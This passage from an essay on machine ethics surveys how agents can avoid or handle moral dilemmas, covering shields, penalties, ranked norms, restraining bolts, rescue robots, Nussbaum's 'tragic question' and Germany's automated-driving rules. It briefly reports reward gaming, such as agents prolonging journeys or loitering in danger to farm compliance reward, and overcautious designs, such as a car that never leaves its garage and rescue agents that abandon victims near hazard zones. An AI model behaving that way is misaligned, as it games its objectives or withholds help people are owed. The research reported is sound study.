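Fixed rankings also have a weakness, which appeared when Dargasz introduced chance. Each of these trials began with the agent's duties in conflict. A collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water, and anyone in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step. The agent always hurried to the rescue. When the chance of drowning was 10% per step, it pushed someone in during 456 of 1,000 trials and completed the rescue in 761. At 30%, it pushed someone in during 450 trials and completed the rescue in only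 413.

Dargasz suggests that people may object more strongly to the ranking when most rescues fail, but a rough calculation supports the opposite view. If waiting one step would have cleared the bridge, as it did on the first map, then at a 10% chance of drowning, waiting would have lost about a tenth of the 761 rescues, or 76, and prevented 456 pushes. At 30%, it would have lost about 124 rescues and prevented 450 pushes. Hurrying therefore achieved more in the second case, even though rescues failed more often. Its value depends on how much difference the extra step makes, not on how likely the rescue is to succeed overall.

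Even so, hurrying led to many pushes per additional rescue in both cases, about six in the first and nearly four in the second, although a push was not necessarily fatal. An agent whose rules ignore probabilities cannot take this ratio into account. Dargasz acknowledges this limitation but points out that letting expected rewards decide is also dangerous. A multi-objective agent might suddenly start pushing people when the chance of drowning rose from 10% to 11%, for no reason that anyone had thought about or approved.

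A person walking across a bridge will soon be out of the way, and predicting this doesn't require detailed knowledge of the particular river. A sensible human rescuer would probably shout and wait a moment. The ranked agent needed some general knowledge of this kind, which neither the ranking nor its shield provided.

### A shield that checks only the next step

The bridge network was trained on single-step episodes, so it could predict whether the next move would push someone into the river, but not whether that move would bring the agent closer to a conflict. The agent could still walk right up to a person on the bridge. If someone else then fell into the river on the far side, the agent was already in the dilemma.

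The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone else was on it, and to stop if it was already there. The agent never learned this more cautious version of the duty, because its training penalised only actual pushes. An agent can therefore have the right rule and still interpret it less cautiously than the person who taught it.

Checking one step at a time can also stop an agent from reaching its goal. On another map with two bridges, someone always stood on the bridge with the shorter route. Dargasz first trained the delivery network without the shield, then added it. The agent kept trying to enter the blocked bridge, the shield kept stopping it, and it delivered no parcels in 1,000 episodes. When Dargasz trained the network with the shield in place, the agent learned to use the other bridge and delivered all 1,000 parcels without pushing anyone. So a shield can lead to better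 plans, but only if the agent takes the shield's restrictions into account when it learns or plans.

Moving the stationary person to the other bridge caused a worse failure. The guard network did not recognise the danger in the new place, and the agent pushed people in 438 times out of 1,000 without detecting any conflict. A designer relying on such a network to identify dilemma states would not have found any.

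Dargasz recommends replacing the guard network with established methods that can look further ahead. In one, a program constructs the shield from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the world changes. This requires a reliable model. Another method trains a network called a safety critic to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a violation, and someone must choose how much estimated risk to allow.

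Backward marking would make the prototype more cautious, but on this map an agent could satisfy it by staying too far from the bridge to rescue anyone in time. The conflict arises only when the first step of the quickest rescue would push somebody into the river, and an agent well back from the bridge would first step onto empty ground. The multi-objective agent avoided the conflict in a much better way, by crossing the river early, but to do that it had to give weight to saving the drowning person and not just to staying out of dilemmas.

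### "As quickly as possible" or "before they drown"?

The wording of the duties affects how many dilemma states there are. In the prototype, rescuing someone as quickly as possible means always taking the next step of the best route the rescue network has learned. Only one move satisfies this duty at any point, so if that move pushes somebody in, the agent's duties conflict.

Dargasz considers replacing this with a duty to rescue people *before they drown*. Suppose someone will drown in twelve steps and the agent needs eight to reach them. The agent can wait up to four steps for the bridge to clear and still satisfy both duties, so the same state is no longer a dilemma.

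The change seems right on that map, because the duty to hurry exists mainly to keep people alive and a short wait does not put anyone's life at risk. But the new wording leaves out the benefit of spending less time in a cold river, even for someone who will survive either way. An agent whose only duty was to prevent drowning could use its spare steps to deliver the parcel first. It would also have no duty to help someone stuck in shallow water with no risk of drowning.

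The duty in that last case is to pull the person out *eventually*, and a shield is badly suited to enforcing it. Computer scientists distinguish *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. Once the agent has pushed somebody in, it has broken a safety property, and nothing it does later can change that. The duty to rescue is a liveness property. However long the agent has left someone in shallow water, it could still help them on the next step, so a shield that waits for a definite violation will never intervene, even if the agent never rescues them.

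Dargasz's solution is to keep both versions of the duty and to rank them on either side of the duty not to push:

1. Rescue people before they drown.
2. Do not push anyone off the bridge.
3. Rescue people as quickly as possible.

An agent with this ranking would wait for the bridge to clear if it had time, push past if it did not, and otherwise hurry. It would also go to help someone who was stuck but in no danger. Dargasz has not tested the ranking, but it seems better than either wording alone.

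The agent still has to know how much time there is. The prototype could not see how long a person had left, and in the trials with chance there was no moment before which a rescue was sure to succeed. Each step of waiting made the person a little more likely to drown. The agent would need a minimum chance of rescue at which waiting still counts as satisfying the first duty, the same kind of limit that the van needed at the fork. Dargasz thinks the moral judge, not the programmer, should have authority over such limits. The limits should also be stated openly in the agent's rules. Otherwise the agent could report that it had no conflict when it had decided to let someone's chances of survival fall.

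Designers could abuse this freedom to reword duties. Suppose the van's designer replaces "do not hit anyone" with "hit as few people as possible". A skidding van can always satisfy the new duty by steering either way, much as Sophie satisfies the duty in Sayre-McCord's fairer morality by saving either child. The planner would find no dilemma states on the mountain, so it would not mark the pass, but the walkers would be in as much danger as before.

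## Can a machine learn which violations a goal is worth?

A shield with a fixed limit restricts deliveries of insulin and souvenirs to the same road. Designers can instead allow every road, set a penalty for each violation, and let the machine work out when a delivery is worth the penalty. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which policy earns the most reward.

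### Putting a price on violations

Suppose a fast delivery over the pass earns the van 10 points, a late delivery by the detour earns 4, and hitting a walker costs w points. Assume that the detour is perfectly safe and that the van completes its delivery even after a skid. With a 1% chance of a skid, the pass earns 10 − 0.01w on average, so the van takes it when

10 − 0.01w > 4, or w < 600.

Nobody has to mark the skid as a dilemma state. If steering left would hit one walker and steering right would hit eight, at w points each, the van would learn to steer left, and only w would count against the pass. The designer can also give each duty its own penalty. If the penalty for blocking the shop door is 2 points, an even chance of having to block it takes 1 point off the fast delivery, and the van still drives down the busy street, which plain backward marking would have ruled out.

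But the inequality doesn't include the cargo. When w is 500, the van takes the pass even if it is carrying souvenirs, and when w is 1,000, it takes the detour even if it is carrying insulin. As long as the two deliveries earn the same points, no value of w gives the right route for both, so the reward has to reflect the moral value of the goal.

Suppose the designer subtracts 1,000 points for any death. The detour raises the patient's risk of dying by 30 percentage points, so delivering the insulin on time should earn 300 points more than delivering it late. If a late delivery to the gift shop is as bad as a 1-in-100,000 chance of a death, delivering the souvenirs on time should earn 0.01 points more than delivering them late. The risk of a skid on the pass subtracts 10 points in both cases, so the van takes the pass when it carries insulin and the detour when it carries souvenirs.

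This is the same calculation as the driver's, with r set to zero and everything multiplied by 1,000. The van can learn how often each road leads to a skid, and which policy does best under the given penalties. It can't learn the penalties this way, because they determine what counts as doing well.

### Ranked objectives

Some designers don't want any reward to outweigh a serious violation, so they rank the agent's objectives in strict (*lexicographic*) order. As in Alcaraz's remedies, a lower objective matters only when the higher ones are tied. If "do not hit anyone" ranks above delivering, the van will not take the pass for any number of delivery points.

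The trouble is that ties are rare when every action carries some risk. Suppose the detour has a 0.001% chance of a skid, and staying parked has no risk and earns nothing. The van's choice then depends on the price of a collision as follows:

| Price of hitting a walker | What the van does |
|---|---|
| Below about 600 | Takes the pass |
| From about 600 to 400,000 | Takes the detour |
| Above 400,000 | Stays parked |

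A strict ranking has the same effect as a penalty in the bottom row. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions, so it ignores its user and stays in the garage.

Ranking the patient first would cause the opposite problem. The van would take the pass for a tiny improvement in the patient's chances, even if a skid were almost certain.

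### A supervisor that checks one step at a time

Emery Neufeld, a computer scientist at TU Wien, has worked with colleagues on agents that follow explicit norms. Their first design, the *normative supervisor* of 2021, resembles a shield. In each state, a theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them. If that would leave no actions, the supervisor keeps those that violate the fewest norms.

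In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) uses another self-driving car example to explain the supervisor's main weakness. The car plans its route without considering the norms, drives down a one-way street, and reaches a private road that it is not allowed to enter. It must either trespass or reverse illegally. The supervisor can pick the lesser violation, but a car that had planned with the norms in mind would have taken a different street. In tests on Pac-Man, every violation that the supervisor failed to prevent happened in a state where every available action broke some norm.

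The next design penalized the agent for every step that broke a norm, to teach it to avoid such steps. The agent broke norms in fewer steps, but the penalty was the same however many norms a step broke. This mattered in a test world called the Travelling Merchant, where the agent collects wood and ore and carries them across a map to a market. Bandits attack it in dangerous areas. The norms require the merchant to stay out of those areas and, if attacked there, to hand over its goods instead of fighting.

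On the test map, the merchant has to cross one dangerous area to reach the market. Once inside, it has already incurred the penalty, so fighting adds no further penalty, and it fights to keep its goods. Neufeld corrected this by having the agent count violations. The agent first minimises the number of steps on which it breaks any norm, giving less weight to later steps. Among the actions that do this equally well, it chooses those that break the fewest norms now, and it considers profit last. With this change, the merchant gives up its goods in the first area and goes around a second one, although the route through the second is more profitable.

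This agent can accept a violation now to avoid several later, which the supervisor alone could not do. But counting violations gives them all equal weight, so blocking a shop door would matter as much as hitting a pedestrian.

Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz (2018) developed an earlier method for handling conflicts between norms. As Neufeld describes it, they wrote norms as logical formulas about sequences of events and had the agent look for the behaviour most likely to satisfy them. Their method resolves conflicts systematically but needs a complete model of the environment in advance, whereas Neufeld's agents can learn by exploring.

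### Why paying for obedience fails

Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the *restraining bolt* in 2019, naming it after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. It attaches a reward to each rule and uses a small program to track whether the agent's behaviour so far satisfies the rule. This gives the agent a memory, which a map of places and times lacks, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier.

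Rewards for compliance work badly when a rule applies only in certain conditions. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. When there are no pedestrians, the car satisfies the rule automatically, so it may learn to prolong its journey to collect more rewards.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes a case in which no size of reward for compliance works. A merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells, and the value of future points shrinks by 10% per step. A rule forbids it to cut wood. The merchant will cut wood anyway unless the reward for compliance is above about 103 points per step. But if the reward is above about 60, the merchant does better by standing in a dangerous area and collecting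 compliance points until bandits have done as much damage as they can.

Their *normative restraining bolt* therefore gives no reward for compliance and penalises violations. They set the penalties by hand, at 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to surrender the goods after an attack. They also forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, which took it through the first dangerous area. It surrendered its goods there and avoided the second area.

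To get this result, Neufeld and colleagues had to reset the tracking program after each violation. Without the reset, once the merchant had entered one dangerous area, the penalty would have continued whether or not it entered the second one, so the merchant would have had no reason to stay out.

### Working out the prices from a ranking

Setting penalties by trial and error becomes difficult when norms conflict. A designer may be sure that one norm matters more than another without knowing how many points each should cost. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), therefore start from a ranking and calculate the prices in three steps:

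1. The program finds the policies that would be best under some set of prices.
2. From these, it selects the one that fits the ranking, with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then of the second, and so on.
3. It calculates the smallest prices at which that policy earns more than every alternative.

Finite penalties can enforce a strict ranking because a small world has a limited number of policies. The van, for example, stayed parked at any penalty above 400,000.

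One test of the method used a merchant with two norms. The more important one was to reach the market before sunset, and the other was to stay out of dangerous areas. Under the second norm alone, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid on the way to the market, but went around the second, where a violation would only have brought in more goods.

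The calculated penalties were 15.5 points for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though reaching the market was the more important norm. Each penalty only has to be large enough to change what the merchant does. The merchant already has a reason to reach the market, where it sells its goods, so it probably needs little extra incentive. It needs a stronger deterrent from dangerous areas because the route through them is profitable. The size of a penalty in a trained agent is therefore poor evidence of how much its designer cares about the norm.

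Neufeld and colleagues prove that if the norms do not conflict, an agent that learns the best policy violates each norm as little as possible. Their exact condition is that in every state, some action is optimal for all the norms at once, which is not the case in a dilemma. When norms conflict, the agent is still guaranteed to respect their ranking, but nothing more. It will violate the top norm as little as possible, even if this means violating a lower one many times.

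The minimum is also of a discounted count, in which later violations weigh less. If the discount is 10% per step, two violations seven steps from now count as about 0.96 of a violation today, so the agent would rather commit those two than one now. That is a serious flaw in an agent meant to look ahead to dilemmas, although a designer can reduce it by discounting the future less.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing. Finding the two prices for a merchant on a small map took about two and a half hours on a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

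### A softer ranking

The 2026 version of the bolt uses neural networks, which can handle much larger worlds, and drops the strict ranking that would keep a car in its garage. Neufeld and colleagues score each policy by adding up its rewards and its compliance with each norm. Compliance with a rank 1 norm counts b times as much as the reward, and compliance with a rank 2 norm counts b² times as much. A very large b reproduces a strict ranking, but with a smaller b, much better compliance with a lower norm can justify slightly worse compliance with a higher one.

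Under this score, the van takes the pass to deliver insulin but not souvenirs. Let the duty not to hit anyone have rank 2 and the duty to keep the patient alive have rank 1, and let b be 10. The 1% risk of a collision then takes 0.01 × 10² = 1 point off the pass's score. A fast delivery scores 10 out of 10 and a late one scores 4, so speed adds (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6 points, which is too little to justify the pass with souvenirs. With insulin, the pass also lowers the patient's risk by 30 percentage points, which adds another 0.3 × 10 = 3 points and justifies taking it. The designer still has to choose b, and any value between about 8 and 32 gives both results. The van would take the pass even for souvenirs if b were lower, and would avoid it even with insulin if b were higher.

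Neufeld and colleagues searched for suitable penalties using a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and 55 pellets. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties, trained five agents on each combination, and compared the agents' scores with b set to 10. One set contained two norms that conflicted directly. A "vegan" norm forbade Pac-Man to eat ghosts, and a higher-ranking "hungry" norm required it to eat one before its score reached 100. Unless its score never reached 100, the best it could do was eat exactly one ghost.

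Two common learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, gave very different results:

| Agent | "Hungry" violations per game | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without norms | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% |
| PPO with both norms | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% |
| DQN without norms | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% |
| DQN with both norms | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |

The PPO agent passed through the conflict almost exactly as its designers wanted, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games. The DQN agent ate a ghost in fewer than one game in ten, but it broke the "hungry" norm in only about four in ten. In roughly half its games it broke neither norm, which seems possible only if its score never reached 100. It avoided the dilemma by failing at the game, much as the merchant did by circling near its home. The figures do not show whether it had learned to do this or just played badly.

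Another set of norms allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, which removes the conflict because eating the blue ghost early satisfies every norm. The PPO agent still ate the orange ghost about 0.4 times per game. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble distinguishing the ghosts, so it may have missed the option that violated no norm. They also found that raising b under these norms improved compliance with the higher norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower one much worse.

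Agents that had to learn from pictures of the screen never mastered the original conflict. The penalty for going hungry comes only when the score reaches 100, long after the agent could have eaten a ghost, and the agents did not learn to connect the penalty to the missed chance. Agents that have to discover by experience which early choices lead to a dilemma generally face this difficulty.

### Planning under several moral theories

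Prices and rankings assume that the designer knows which moral view is right. The planner that Kolker and colleagues tested on Hal, the diabetic who has lost his insulin, accepts several views at once. It calculates from known probabilities rather than learning from experience. It follows Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of *hypothetical retrospection*, in which someone imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

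The planner checks each possible result of each policy against several moral theories. It records an objection under a theory if another policy led to a better result by that theory's standards and people could have foreseen this, so bad luck alone is not enough. The planner multiplies the probability of each result by the number of objections to it, adds these up to get the policy's "non-acceptability", and picks the policy with the lowest total. If no policy scores zero, Kolker and colleagues treat the situation as a moral dilemma.

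In the full experiment, Hal's delivery is 200 minutes away, and he can reconsider every ten minutes. He may be caught on the way to Carla's house, and he may leave money there. The authors varied the theories and their ranking:

| Theories and ranking | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare rank equally | Steals the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare ranks first | Steals the insulin | 0 |
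| Carla's welfare ranks first | Waits at home | 0 |
| Both rank equally with a ban on stealing | Steals the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on uncompensated stealing rank equally, above Carla's welfare | Steals it and leaves as much money as he can | 0.147 |

Stealing raised Hal's expected welfare by 1.28 units compared with waiting, and lowered Carla's by 1.10. The planner therefore passes through the conflict for a small overall gain when the two rank equally, and avoids it when Carla ranks first, even though this leaves Hal worse off.

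The zeros are misleading because a strict ranking blocks any objection that a higher-ranked theory overrules. Hal is still in great danger if he waits, and Carla is still in some danger if he steals, but the score doesn't show this dilemma. The van's dilemma disappeared in the same way when its designer reworded "do not hit anyone".

The score also measures how likely an objection is but ignores how serious it is. Suppose one route is certain to break a promise and another has a 1% chance of killing someone. If a theory about promises and a theory about killing rank equally, the planner chooses the route that might kill. If the theory about killing ranks first, the slightest difference in the risk of death outweighs any number of broken promises. A single theory that weighed both harms would avoid this, but the designer would again have to decide how much each harm counts.

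Kolker and colleagues handle ordinary goals separately, by giving the planner a budget for reaching them. The planner discards any policy expected to exceed the budget and picks the most acceptable of the rest. This would work for the souvenir delivery, since the van would take the detour whenever the shop could tolerate the delay. But if the detour exceeded the budget, the planner would discard it and choose the pass, however small the shop's loss.

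### An assigned rescue and other victims

Rescue robots face a conflict in which keeping out can itself cost lives. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compare five designs for a rescue vehicle that a user has told to save a particular person. On the way it may come across other victims, and it is supposed to stay out of hazard zones. The designs differ in what they take into account:

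- The **Amoral** agent just carries out the assigned rescue.
- The **Utilitarian** agent also picks up other victims when this raises its score.
- The **Deontic** agent carries out the assigned rescue but avoids hazard zones.
- The **Utilitarian-Deontic** agent picks up other victims and avoids hazard zones.
- The **Dutiful** agent does the same, but turns aside for another victim only if it can still reach the assigned one in time.

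The authors ran each agent through the same 1,000 random scenarios. Each had five victims and five hazard zones on a grid of 400 cells, and the vehicle could carry two people. A victim whom the vehicle had not reached within 45 time units was lost. In one version of the experiment, entering a hazard cell took five extra units of time. In the other, it broke the rule but caused no delay, with these results:

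| Agent | Assigned victims rescued, out of 1,000 | Enters hazard zones |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 1,000 | Yes |
| Utilitarian | 633 | Yes |
| Deontic | 811 | Never |
| Utilitarian-Deontic | 507 | Never |
| Dutiful | 811 | Never |

The Dutiful agent saved more people overall than the Utilitarian-Deontic agent (1.54 per scenario against 1.36), and also more of the people it had been sent to save. Because it checks the deadline, it avoids a conflict between saving the assigned victim and saving a stranger.

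Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral behaviour, but their results are at least as good an argument for looking further ahead. The Utilitarian agent calculates its score only up to the moment it picks up the extra victim. Carrying someone adds 50 points and a trip of four cells subtracts about 4, so the agent nearly always diverts to pick up the extra victim. The assigned victim's death subtracts 100 points, but the calculation leaves it out if it happens after the pickup. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would often refuse the same diversion, even if it gave commitments no special weight.

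The Dutiful agent's avoidance of hazard zones did more harm. When hazards caused no delay, the Amoral agent rescued every assigned victim, while the Deontic and Dutiful agents each lost 189. The zones covered at most a fifth of the map, so most of these victims were probably inside one, where the two agents would not go. When hazards did cause delay, the Deontic agent completed more assigned rescues than the Amoral agent (813 against 726), because driving through the zones made the Amoral agent too late to save some victims.

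A rule against entering hazard zones may protect the vehicle or the people it is carrying, and in a real fire that could justify leaving someone behind. In the version without delays, however, entering a zone did no harm beyond breaking the rule, and the agents that kept out gave up 189 rescues. If each entry had carried a penalty of 20 points and each rescue had earned 100, those agents would have gone in for a victim just inside the edge of a zone.

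## When should others keep an agent out of a dilemma?

The designers who barred the rescue vehicle from hazard zones made a choice for it, and as a result the vehicle left some victims behind. People make such choices for one another too. A road authority can close a mountain pass, and a parent can stop a child from promising to be at two parties at once. Outsiders can also do things that the agent can't, such as rebuilding the road that the driver at the fork has to take as it is.

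### Three ways to prevent a dilemma

To spare drivers the choice between two walkers, an authority could close the pass, which *forbids* them to go where the dilemma might arise. It could build a footpath well away from the bend, which *removes the conflict* because a skidding van would then hit nobody. Or it could pay for a helicopter to carry urgent medicine, which *adds an option* without changing the pass.

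Suppose that vans cross the mountains 1,000 times a year, 20 times with insulin and 980 times with souvenirs. As before, each crossing of the pass has a 1% chance of killing a walker, and the detour is safe but raises an insulin patient's risk of dying by 30 percentage points. If the helicopter is also safe, the expected deaths each year are:

| Policy | Walkers | Additional patients |
|---|---|---|
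| Leave the pass open | 10 | 0 |
| Close it to everyone | 0 | 6 |
| Close it except to urgent medicine | 0.2 | 0 |
| Leave it open and build the footpath | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it open and pay for the helicopter | 9.8 | 0 |

Closing the pass saves more people than it kills, but it's a crude measure, because souvenir drivers cause almost all the danger and the closure harms only patients. Exempting medicine from the closure works much better. Providing the helicopter alone does little because the souvenir drivers have no use for it. An added option protects other people only if the agents who endanger them choose it, so the authority would need to combine the helicopter with a ban.

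The policies also affect drivers' freedom differently. A ban restricts careful drivers as well as reckless ones, and takes the decision away from people who might have made it well. The footpath leaves drivers free to go wherever they like and makes their choice matter less, but somebody has to pay for it.

### Nussbaum's tragic question

Marcus wanted people to arrange their institutions as well as their own lives so that duties seldom conflict. In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) explains how we might notice that an institution needs changing. Every choice raises "the obvious question" of what to do. Some choices also raise "the tragic question" of whether the agent has any option that is not seriously wrong. Cost-benefit analysis helps answer the obvious question. Nussbaum thinks it can't answer the tragic one, and often hides it by making the obvious question seem like the only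 one.

One of Nussbaum's examples, which Schwenkler quotes in *A “Tragic Question” of Academic Life*, comes from her own career. When she was an assistant professor at Harvard, the philosophy department's colloquia began at five o'clock, when the childcare centres closed. Parents had to fail either their colleagues or their children, and whichever they chose each week, their choice would not have changed the timetable. Nussbaum blames "obtuseness", because the men who had set the timetable had never considered that someone might be both a good colleague and a child's main carer.

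The people who face a dilemma are often badly placed to remove it, which is a good reason for others to help. The parents in one department found it hard to complain about late lectures. One evening, when a lecture had run past six, the philosopher Robert Nozick stood up and announced that he had to collect his son from hockey practice. Nozick had tenure, so he could draw attention to himself at little risk.

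*Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) describes a dilemma with higher stakes. Poor parents in parts of India may keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. Nussbaum holds that a just society owes each person an adequate level of the ten capabilities that Tessman borrowed from her, including those that depend on health and education. Parents who can secure only health or only education for a child must wrong the child whatever they do. Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more to a family than the child's lost wages. According to Nussbaum, the programme has almost eliminated illiteracy there.

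Kerala's school meal addressed the cause of the conflict, so parents who had always wanted to educate their children could do so. A ban on child labour alone would have got some children into school, but the poorest families would have gone hungry or broken the law.

In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, Nussbaum (2014) credits Tamil Nadu with pioneering the school meal, which Kerala then adopted. From 2001, India's Supreme Court ordered schools nationwide to provide it, with guidelines on calories and protein. The two states showed that a fairly poor government could remove a conflict that many people had considered an unavoidable part of poverty.

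Nussbaum thinks a choice can be tragic even when one option is clearly better. The economist Amartya Sen argued that we cannot rank the alternatives in a tragic choice. Nussbaum replies with the example of Eteocles, who kills his brother in a play by Aeschylus. She thinks the alternative, the destruction of the whole city, was clearly worse, but that killing his brother was still a horrible wrong. An official who knows which option is best may therefore still need to ask the tragic question. For example, a US welfare rule may require a single mother to work full-time when she can't get good care for her child. Even if taking the job is clearly her best option, the rule is bad.

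Someone who denies that genuine dilemmas exist can accept most of this. Schwenkler admires Nussbaum's question but rejects her claim that taking it seriously means accepting that some wrongdoing is inescapable. On his view, the parents at Harvard might do no wrong by leaving the colloquium. But the timetable would still put them under needless pressure, and the department would still have a reason to change it.

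### What prevention costs

The obvious objection to Nussbaum is that prevention uses time and money that could do good elsewhere. Suppose the footpath costs £5 million and lasts fifty years. Compared with leaving the pass open only to urgent medicine, it would save 0.2 lives a year, or ten over its lifetime, at £500,000 each. If gritting other roads would save lives at £50,000 each, the authority could save a hundred people for the same money. Building the footpath would then spare drivers a dilemma but save about ninety fewer people.

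This calculation is an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and it seems able to include prevention. The driver's calculation at the fork left out the footpath only because the driver couldn't build one. Posner (2000) defends the method on practical grounds in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a comment on papers from the conference for which Nussbaum wrote. He argues that the method's value to policymakers does not depend on solving philosophical problems. The road authority can compare footpaths with grit without knowing whether a skidding driver wrongs the person they hit.

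Nussbaum reasonably replies that someone who goes without a basic entitlement suffers a distinctive kind of harm, which nobody would have to suffer in a fully just society. A child who misses school because her family needs her wages has a claim against the state, even if spending the school-meal money on business subsidies could produce a larger total benefit. The claim gives the state a reason to keep looking for a solution after it has chosen the best option available this year. But to decide which of two such claims to meet first, the state will still need some way of comparing harms.

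Preventing a dilemma can also destroy some of the value that gave rise to it. Schwenkler's own department held only a few colloquia each semester and met as a department once or twice a year, which left people time for their families, but he admitted that something was lost. A master's student commented on his post that talks in their programme took place only once or twice a semester and professors rarely came. Near the end of the second year, the student had still not met all of the full-time staff, who numbered fewer than ten. Moving a weekly colloquium to three o'clock would have preserved more of its value than abolishing it.

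The number of dilemmas to prevent depends partly on how much we think people are owed. Nussbaum warns that if a country sets the required level of each capability too high, tragic conflicts will be everywhere and ingenuity won't resolve them. If it sets the level too low, the conflicts disappear but people get less than human dignity requires. A fall in the number of recorded dilemmas is therefore good news only if the standards have stayed the same. A government could eliminate the parents' dilemma by declaring that two years of schooling is enough, just as the van's designer could eliminate the skid dilemma by rewording the van's duties.

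Van Domselaar (2014), in *The fragility of rightness*, doubts that good institutions could ever remove all serious conflicts. Nussbaum thinks that careful planning can usually meet everybody's basic claims, and she criticised Bernard Williams's more pessimistic view as "a recipe for social lassitude". Van Domselaar accepts that clever laws and policies make conflicts rarer, but sees no reason to assume that they can always prevent them. Conflicts also come from human nature, the limits of technology, shortages of time, and institutions that nobody can change at the moment of choice. After a storm, for example, even an excellent road authority may have only ten snowploughs for eleven villages.

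Polidori (2023), in *Tragedy as an Independent Real-World Phenomenon*, calls conditions *locally inescapable* if nobody can change them at the time but people can change them later, and *globally inescapable* if nobody can ever change them. The skid is locally inescapable for the driver, who can't build a footpath in one second, but escapable for the authority, which has years to build one. Van Domselaar's objection shows that some conflicts will remain, but an authority can't tell which ones until it has tried to remove them.

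### The German rule for self-driving vehicles

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to draw up ethical guidelines. The commission published twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The fifth requires designers to build vehicles so that critical situations "do not arise in the first place". The commission explicitly includes dilemmas, which it describes as situations in which a vehicle has to "decide" between two evils that cannot be traded off against each other.

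The rule lists several means of prevention, which together cover all three of the road authority's methods. Restricting a vehicle to controllable traffic environments bars it from places where it might face a dilemma. "Intelligent" road infrastructure can remove hazards. Better brakes and sensors give the vehicle more options when something goes wrong, and warning signals do the same for people in its path. The commission also wants vehicles to drive defensively and anticipate trouble.

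Rule 5 requires prevention only as far as current technology allows, and the second rule permits the state to license automated vehicles if they do less harm than human drivers, even if some risk remains. This is sensible, because if automated vehicles killed half as many people as human drivers do, a country that refused to license them until they could never face a dilemma would let many people die.

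The commission gives partial instructions for the conflicts that remain. A vehicle must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people, and it must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend so much on the circumstances that nobody can write an ethically unquestionable rule for them in advance. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not culpable. The commission does not think programmers can turn such judgments into general instructions.

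The commission nevertheless accepts that programming a vehicle to minimise the number of injuries may be justifiable. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody yet knows who will be harmed. The programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally, which is close to Hansson's condition for acceptable risks. The members could not agree on what a vehicle should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

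The commission was also wary of too much prevention. It wrote that no ethical rule "always places safety before freedom", and that greater safety alone could not justify making everyone use automated vehicles. In the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, also explains why no one should have to give up control of their car. Putting all vehicles under central control might prevent many collisions, but the commission considered this questionable unless the system could rule out total surveillance of road users.

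The commission's discussion of tired drivers takes the concern for freedom too far. It compares a car that will not start if the driver has skipped a required break with a care robot that forces patients to take their medicine. It leaves open whether a legislature might permit this, but says that people must keep the right to decide for themselves in both cases. A patient who refuses a pill usually endangers only themselves, but a driver who falls asleep may kill a pedestrian, and the right to risk one's own life does not include a right to risk other people's.

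Official approval of automated vehicles is a form of prevention by others, since it lets a public body decide, before a vehicle meets any conflict, where and under what conditions it may drive. The commission had insisted that the state license and monitor these vehicles. The federal government adopted a plan to implement the commission's rules on 23 August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The commission's work then formed the basis of Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, which came into force in July 2021. That act and a June 2022 decree on approving and operating such vehicles established official approval in law.

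*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers look for conflicts between values while they are still building a vehicle, as a way to prevent dilemmas. The developers start with rough assumptions about what people care about, and model how the vehicle will interact with those people. They search the model for situations in which the vehicle can't satisfy every value, show these to the people affected, and revise the design.

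In one example, cyclists feel intimidated when automated vehicles pass them, even though the vehicles keep to the legal distance. Showing cyclists simulated encounters on different surfaces and in different light might reveal that they also mind the noise and the splashing. The designers could then make the vehicles leave more room on wet roads. This conflict is too minor for a court to treat as a dilemma, but it may arise thousands of times a day and is easy to prevent once somebody has noticed it.

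Rakow and colleagues would also give each vehicle a *value-aligned operational design domain*, which specifies the situations in which it may decide for itself, the values that take priority there, and when it must hand control to someone else. A van that returned control to its driver as the skid began would have avoided the dilemma itself but left the driver to face it. The German rules therefore require designers to make abrupt emergency handovers almost unnecessary, and to have the vehicle reach a safe condition without human help. Rakow and colleagues describe a method but do not measure whether vehicles designed this way meet fewer conflicts.

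### Are trolley cases a useful test?

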